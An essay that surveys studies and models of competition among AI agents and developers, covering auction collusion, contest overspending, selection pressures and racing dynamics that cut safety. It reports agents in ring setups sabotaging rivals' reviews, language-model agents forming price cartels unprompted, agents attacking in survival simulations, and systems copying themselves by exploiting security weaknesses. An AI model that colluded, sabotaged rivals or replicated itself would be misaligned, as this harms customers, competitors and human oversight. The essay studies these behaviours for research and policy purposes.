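Belonging to a group also made agents more willing to harm outsiders. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a research field in which 50 agents review each other's papers, and some belong to rings of five. Under two acceptance rules, ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sabotaged rivals' papers 75% and 80% of the time when they had the chance, compared with 12% and 20% for other reviewers. A ring gains when outsiders' papers fail, so some sabotage served its interests. Most people in comparable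 experiments avoided harming outsiders, but those experiments gave them a harmless way to help their own group.

### Why the same agents can collude

Language models can also restrain competition without being prompted to. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a market with three buyers and three sellers, each aiming to maximise its own profit over eight rounds. The agents could send each other messages, but their instructions didn't suggest any use for them. All 13 models, which date from 2025, formed cartels in some games. Sellers agreed on minimum prices or took turns to make the best sale. A separate model rated the games for anti-competitive conduct, and the share rated at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. These figures depend on that model's judgement, but many messages explicitly proposed minimum prices.

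Agents that can't talk to each other may still avoid a price war if they can see what their rival does. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), 94% of the written reasoning by agents that could see their rival's prices mentioned ideas such as avoiding price wars or keeping margins high. The figure was 34% for agents that saw mainly their own payoffs, and most of their reasoning was about which prices had paid well.

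Members of a cartel, like contestants in a low-spending contest, all earn more when they all compete less. Agents that care about their own profit over many rounds therefore have a reason to collude, which agents that care only about being ahead lack. When Yao and colleagues' two agents both cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, each earns 0.4 more, but the difference between their profits stays the same. The same model could therefore collude in one market and overspend in another if the reward changed. A cartel takes its extra profit from its customers, whereas contestants who agree to spend less may simply avoid waste.

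The payment rule can change how AI agents bid even when the reward stays the same. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) ran 1,000 experiments, each with a million auctions, in which the agents used a simple trial-and-error method called Q-learning. When the winner paid the second-highest bid, bidding settled at the Nash equilibrium. When the winner paid its own bid, the average bid fell to 0.24 for an item worth 1, far below the Nash level.

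Suppose the bids are 0.3 and 0.2. A winner that pays its own bid can save money by cutting it to just above 0.2. A winner that pays the second-highest bid pays 0.2 either way, so it has no reason to bid less.

This kind of tacit collusion depends on the learning method. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that most combinations of algorithms reached Nash equilibrium, and that even Q-learning did so from different starting values. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) adds that the bidding systems on large advertising platforms mostly spread a fixed budget over many auctions instead. Losers paid nothing in these auctions, so the results are weak evidence about contests.

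### What happens when success decides who stays?

Selection can change how language models behave even if they don't know about it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions copied from one of the five most profitable agents and then altered. The agents never learned how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt.

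In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for the length of answers instead, accuracy fell to 10%, because agents with shorter answers survived and made more mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which agents left at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though not significantly. This comparison helps separate the effects of selection from those of the rewriting itself.

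These agents were not in a contest, because one agent's answer didn't affect what another earned. Other studies select among agents that do affect each other, but they don't measure spending on a prize. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) describes selection that removes agents according to how they rank against current rivals, but a match score doesn't show what either side spent. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which the more successful strategies gained places in the population. Refusing to cooperate did well when each game was likely to end soon, but it isn't spite, because it benefits the player who refuses.

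Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to others and the top half survived each generation. Generosity increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running on GPT-4o. The study had no comparison group in which agents were removed at random, so the models' habits when writing new strategies may explain the difference.

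In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive. Attacks disappeared when every agent survived and competed only to reproduce. The paper attributes all this behaviour to what the model had learned in training. Agents that need a mate also have a clear reason not to attack potential mates, so the result doesn't show that selection removed aggression.

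None of these studies shows selection producing agents that lower their own payoffs to harm rivals, but none tested for this in a contest where effort reduced an agent's payoff.

### Imitation, faulty reasoning or selection?

If AI agents overspent in a contest, there would be at least three possible causes. They might be copying people, who usually overspend and whose writing they learned from. They might misjudge the best bid. Or selection might have favoured agents that accepted a lower payoff in order to beat their rivals.

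The evidence so far suggests that language models don't simply imitate people in contests and auctions. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which 67% of people's bids were above that. In their own early simulations, 66% of the models' bids were below it and only 12% above. Of the five models they later tested, only Claude 3.5 Haiku erred mostly by overbidding, as people do. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people beat language models in a contest where players divide a budget of 100 among nine states. The models chose more stereotyped divisions than people did and favoured salient numbers.

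Faulty reasoning explains more of the errors. Among the models Shah and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, bid almost exactly at equilibrium, while the small Llama-3-8B made large mistakes. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found that models with high estimates of an item's value bid so aggressively that they overpaid, but that they overpaid less when they could see past results. Mistakes can also weaken competition, as in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), where some agents gave up or offered to sell at cost.

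Good play in a familiar game may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models often find the textbook solution because it appears in their training data. Disguising the game would help test this. Teo also found no published comparison of people and language models in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

Each cause calls for a different comparison:

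| Cause | What it predicts | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The same errors as people make | Have people and models play the same disguised contest |
| Faulty reasoning | Smaller errors with stronger models or clearer feedback | Vary the model and the feedback |
| Selection on relative success | Spending that changes over generations and depends on whom agents must beat | Vary the comparison group, and include random removal |

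Kanchi's experiment identifies a fourth cause, rewarding agents for being ahead. It shows how agents respond to such a reward, but not whether selection would lead them to act that way without one.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on selection could adapt Pilgrim and colleagues' method to a Tullock contest. Suppose 40 agents compete in groups of four for a shared prize of 100, with r = 1.2. Each gets a new budget every round, so none can go bankrupt, and its instructions tell it only to earn as much as it can. After every few rounds, ten agents leave, and altered copies of others replace them. The experiment would have three versions:

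| Who leaves | Who supplies the replacement | Predicted effort of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest earner in each permanent group of four | Another member of the same group | 30 |
| The ten lowest earners of all 40, who change groups every round | Any of the other 30 | 23.1 |
| Ten agents chosen at random | Any of the other 30 | No prediction from selection |

The Nash effort is 22.5 in all three versions, but only the first should lead to overdissipation. If spending rose equally in all three, the likely cause would be the way the model rewrites instructions. If spending started high and stayed there, imitation or faulty reasoning would be more likely.

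The agents should not know who leaves or why. A capable model that knew the lowest earner would be replaced might work out that it should spend 30 and do so in the first round, before any selection. Researchers should also describe the contest in several ways. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer did something similar in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), stressing to some bidders that low bids save money and to others that high bids win more often. Finally, researchers should keep some of the original agents out of selection, then match them against the survivors to see whether the survivors spend more against the same opponents.

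## Should competing AI systems be expected to escalate wastefully?

No one has yet tested selection on AI agents in a contest, so predictions about real competition are inferences from the models. The models suggest that the companies developing the most capable AI systems are the most likely to overspend, and agents bidding in ordinary auctions the least likely. But a race between developers could be wasteful even without selection, because self-interested rivals may together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. They may also cut safety precautions to stay ahead.

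### Five conditions

Selection on relative payoff should lead to serious overspending if five conditions hold:

1. Contestants lose their effort whether or not they win. If only the winner pays, spending can rise above the Nash level but not above the value of the prize.
2. The prize is roughly fixed. If effort makes the prize bigger, high spending may pay for itself.
3. Success means doing better than rivals. Contestants who judge themselves by their own profit have no reason to go beyond the Nash level.
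4. There are few independent competitors, so that each one's effort noticeably harms the others.
5. Leaving is costly or impossible. Otherwise contestants who expect a loss will drop out.

The fourth condition determines how much selection adds. If all rivals meet in a single Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100, the totals are:

| Rivals | Total effort, Nash | Total effort under selection | Increase |
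|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 80 | 100 | 25% |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 11% |

Total effort exceeds the prize only if r is above 1, and nobody has measured r for any kind of AI competition. The test can therefore show where overspending is plausible but not how large it would be. Three kinds of competition compare as follows:

| Condition | Developers seeking chips and a technical lead | Products seeking users | Agents bidding or trading |
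|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is lost | Mostly | Partly | Seldom, except when racing to be fastest |
| Prize is fixed | Only in the short run | Partly | Mostly |
| Success is relative | Partly | Partly | Only if the operator rewards it |
| Few independent rivals | Yes | Yes, counting companies | Depends on how copies count |
| Leaving is costly | Yes | Not very | No |

### Developers racing for chips and the lead

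A developer may never recover the cost of training a new model if a rival overtakes it within weeks. This can easily happen because the leading companies are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that the gap between leading American developers seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than 6 to 12 months.

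Developers and the companies that supply their computing power have also made commitments that are hard to escape. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects large technology firms to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount. The Bank estimates that these firms' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion.

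Such commitments make quitting less worthwhile. Suppose a company has already spent or committed 80 of the 100 that its next model will cost. Dropping out would save only 20, so if winning is worth 100, the company should continue as long as its chance of winning is above 20%, even though it would not have started at those odds.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The warning concerns who would bear the losses if expectations fell. It doesn't show that companies are spending more than a lead in AI will be worth, because nobody knows that value.

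The prize can also grow, since better models can be put to new uses and attract new customers. The supply of advanced chips is closer to fixed in the short run, but when developers bid up chip prices, most of the extra money goes to the chipmakers. Like the bribe in Posner's example, this is a transfer rather than a loss to society.

Whether success is relative depends on who provides the money. A lender who wants to be repaid cares about a company's own profit, while an investor who wants to back the winner cares about the company's rank. Rankings of models by capability usually leave out what each model cost. Funding companies by such rankings could push spending even higher than selection on relative payoff would, because relative payoff subtracts a contestant's own costs. If investors keep funding whoever is ahead, whatever the cost, developers will spend as much as they can raise.

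### Products competing for users

Companies also compete to supply personal agents, programs that handle email, bookings and purchases for their users. A company loses the money it spends on advertising or free trials if the user picks another agent, but money it spends on making its agent more useful benefits the agent's users even if the company never becomes the market leader.

The prize is roughly fixed if companies compete for people who already use such an agent and want only one. It grows if they attract people who have never used one. A company with other products can abandon an unsuccessful agent fairly cheaply, but its other income also lets it keep making losses for years to hold a rival back.

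Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection in markets comes mainly from consumer choice, although companies can also succeed by manipulating consumers. If users reward agents for doing their job well, competition should mostly produce better agents. But if the winner is whichever product takes up most of a user's day, companies may spend heavily on holding attention that users would rather give to something else.

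### Agents that bid and trade

When two agents bid for the same concert ticket, usually only the winner pays, and an agent that doesn't like the price can stop bidding at no cost. Ordinary auctions therefore don't meet the first and last conditions. A user who wants a cheap ticket also has no reason to care whether a rival overpaid for another one.

Trading can be different. Suppose five firms pay for faster connections so that their agents can react first to a price change. Every firm pays, but the fastest takes the whole profit, so this is close to an all-pay auction. If a year of such profits is worth 100, self-interested firms would spend 100 in total on average, and firms selected for relative payoff would spend 125.

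The higher figure requires someone to choose agents by comparing them with their direct rivals. A firm that always keeps the better of two agents, even if both made a loss, might reach it, but a firm that switches off any agent that loses money will not.

### Do copies count as one competitor?

Thousands of agents may run on the same model. How many competitors they count as depends on whether someone keeps or replaces them individually or as a group, and on whether they compete with each other.

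Suppose two models each run 1,000 agents. The agents meet in pairs, and each pair competes for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest with r = 1. The Nash effort for agents that act independently is 25. Applying Schaffer's condition gives these results:

| What selection removes | Whom an agent meets | Stable effort of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest earners among all 2,000 agents | Anyone | 25 |
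| The model whose agents earn less on average | Anyone | 25 |
| The model whose agents earn less on average | Only agents of the other model | 50 |

In the last row, the 2,000 agents are in effect two competitors, because every unit that one model's agents gain or lose affects their standing against a single rival. In the middle row, half of an agent's contests are against copies of itself, where extra effort is a pure loss for the model. This brings the stable effort back down to 25.

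If copies of the same model could recognise each other and agree not to compete, they would spend nothing on contests with each other and 50 on each contest with the rival model. Their cooperation would save effort within each model but would not reduce spending between the two.

These results come from calculations rather than observations, but they suggest what to look for. Companies often update or replace a model for all its users at once, so a market with thousands of agents may behave like one with very few competitors.

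### Does selection act on AI systems?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces will lead to selection among AI systems. Systems differ, and developers copy the more successful ones. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems, meaning those that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

One example compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will tend to outperform the first, and companies that use it will gain an advantage over those that don't. AI systems could also evolve quickly, because many generations could pass within minutes.

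Selfishness of this kind wouldn't necessarily lead to overspending. An agent that breaks the law at a profit raises its own payoff. Overspending requires agents that lower their own payoff because doing so lowers their rivals' payoffs even more, and Hendrycks's example gives no reason to expect that.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists selection pressures among seven factors that can make interactions between AI agents dangerous. It notes that an earlier survey of AI risks also took an evolutionary view, but applied it mainly to firms and states. Selection among companies could raise their spending on AI even if their AI systems never evolved to compete with each other.

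Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication than to the natural selection in the wild that Hendrycks relies on, because humans decide which systems to develop, copy and release. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and developers can likewise reject systems that deceive or seek power. Developers also borrow ideas from each other and make large planned changes, whereas evolution in nature mostly works through small inherited differences. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could become dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human control.

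*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security weaknesses.

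Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training methods, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. A language model that misleads a user doesn't spread as a result. Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an open ecosystem until someone defines measurable thresholds.

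Human control is less reassuring about wasteful spending than about selfishness. Breeders also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". A company that always keeps the version that beat its rival could select for overspending while controlling every step. But people, unlike natural selection, can notice the losses and change what they reward.

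### Races that need no selection

Self-interested rivals can also spend, between them, nearly as much as the prize is worth if each leader expects to lose the lead eventually. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, analyse two players who fight a series of battles for one final prize. In their model, the order of wins matters more than the number of battles.

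When battles follow Tullock's rule with r = 1, a single battle uses up 50% of the prize in Nash equilibrium, and the formulas give 64% for a best-of-three contest. The total stays this low because whoever loses the first battle has only a one-in-eight chance of winning overall and nearly gives up, so the leader can relax too. Deng and colleagues prove that this discouragement keeps total effort well below the prize in every longer contest of this type. The same is true of a tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting a set number of battles ahead.

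Spending rises when a lead is easy to lose. Suppose the leader keeps the lead in each round by winning one battle, while the challenger has to win two in a row to take it. Whoever leads after the last round gets the prize. Total effort is 31% of the prize with one round, 80% with five rounds and about 91% with a very large number of rounds. The challenger takes the lead in only one round in eight, but in a long race every leader can expect to fall behind at some point, and challengers have reason to keep trying.

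If the challenger needs three wins in a row, total effort approaches 99.8% of the prize as the race gets longer. It never exceeds 100%, as in any Nash equilibrium. Deng and colleagues apply the model to markets where new technology repeatedly lets challengers catch up. AI seems to fit, although developers also earn revenue before the race ends. Ordinary self-interest could explain nearly all of the high spending by AI companies, so that spending is weak evidence of selection.

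#### Racing by cutting safety

Developers may also try to win by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's success, from 0 (the team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

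Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and all choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by 1/μ per unit, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

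| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and more teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and differences in capability are large. If μ is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

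These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but they show that spending can be a poor measure of the harm. Cutting safety may save a developer money, so total spending could fall while the danger rises.

### Does the spending create value?

Much of the spending on AI produces something people use, unlike a stag's roaring. The Bank of England reports that AI investment has supported global growth. Data centres can serve customers after a race is over, and customers may benefit even from a model that came second.

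As in a patent race, such benefits can outweigh the contestants' losses. If four developers each spend 30 on a prize of 100, together they overspend by 20. The public benefit makes up for this if each developer's work is worth at least 5 more to the public than customers pay for it.

Whether competition is wasteful depends on how much each additional unit of effort achieves. If four developers train nearly identical models, the public gets most of the benefit from the first, and the other three may mainly affect who earns the profit. Competition can still lower prices and lead to different ideas, so some duplication is worth paying for. The hardest things to justify are effort that only shifts users or chips from one company to another and speed that developers gain by accepting more risk to the public.

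### What could slow a race?

Animals often settle contests without escalating, by comparing their strength or respecting ownership. Similar methods might restrain AI developers, but each could also make their race worse.

#### Comparing capabilities

If outsiders could verify that one developer was far ahead, the others might stop spending on a race they couldn't win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a big enough advantage takes every precaution. But if the top two teams are close, the leader's level of safety is the gap between them divided by enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Publishing accurate rankings could therefore be dangerous when leading companies are only a few months apart.

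Verifying precautions may be better than publishing rankings. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. They could confirm that a developer was following a safety rule without telling its rivals how far ahead it was.

#### Owning compute and sharing the prize

Clear rights to a share of the available computing power would reduce the need to fight over it. But someone would have to allocate those rights, and companies could then compete for them by lobbying. Companies that received nothing might take large risks, like Grafen's desperados. Allowing companies to sell or rent out their shares would help, since a newcomer could buy access.

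Sharing the prize in proportion to effort leaves both the Nash effort and the evolutionarily stable effort unchanged, although it helped people to learn in experiments. Giving every contestant an equal part of the prize, whatever it spends, reduces the incentive to spend. With four developers, a prize of 100 and r = 1.2, dividing half of the prize equally would cut total effort under selection from 120 to 60. Companies could do something similar by owning shares in each other, which should also reduce enmity, but they might then stop competing on price and quality as well.

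#### Caps on spending

A spending cap reduces waste even if contestants still want to beat each other. If nobody in the same example could spend more than 15, all four would spend 15 and earn 10 each, instead of spending 30 and losing 5. But it is hard to cap everything that helps a developer win. A limit on chips would encourage developers to spend more on researchers or data, and a limit on training would leave them free to spend on advertising.

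Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei instead suggests that governments should be able to block unsafe training, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. In Lifland's model, this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though the forecast is uncertain. A rule that applied to every company would at least not make cautious companies fall behind.

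#### Restraint by one company

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a rival would need to copy it. Lifland's model suggests that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continued in the meantime.

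The delay shows that a leading developer can hold back for a while without leaving the race. It provides little evidence about whether restraint can last when success depends on relative payoff, because holding back then helps rivals more than it helps the developer.

Amodei argues that restraint can attract employees and customers, which gives other companies a reason to copy it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and Amodei reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If this effect is strong enough, safety helps a company win the contest. The evidence is Anthropic's own account, and Amodei accepts that there is also commercial pressure in the other direction.

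#### Agreements

An agreement can help its members even if one rival refuses to join. Suppose four developers compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, and three agree to spend 10 each. The fourth then does best by spending about 25. The three members earn 8.3 each, compared with 6.3 in Nash equilibrium, and the outsider earns 20.5.

Members that care about their own profit should therefore keep such an agreement if the alternative is a return to the Nash equilibrium. Members will probably abandon it if investors or governments judge them against the outsider, because the agreement leaves them 12 behind instead of level.

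Amodei and Lifland disagree about how extensive an agreement must be. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland expects it to take many years to make the risk very small. An American lead of 6 to 12 months would be too short for a slowdown that long, so China would probably have to take part.
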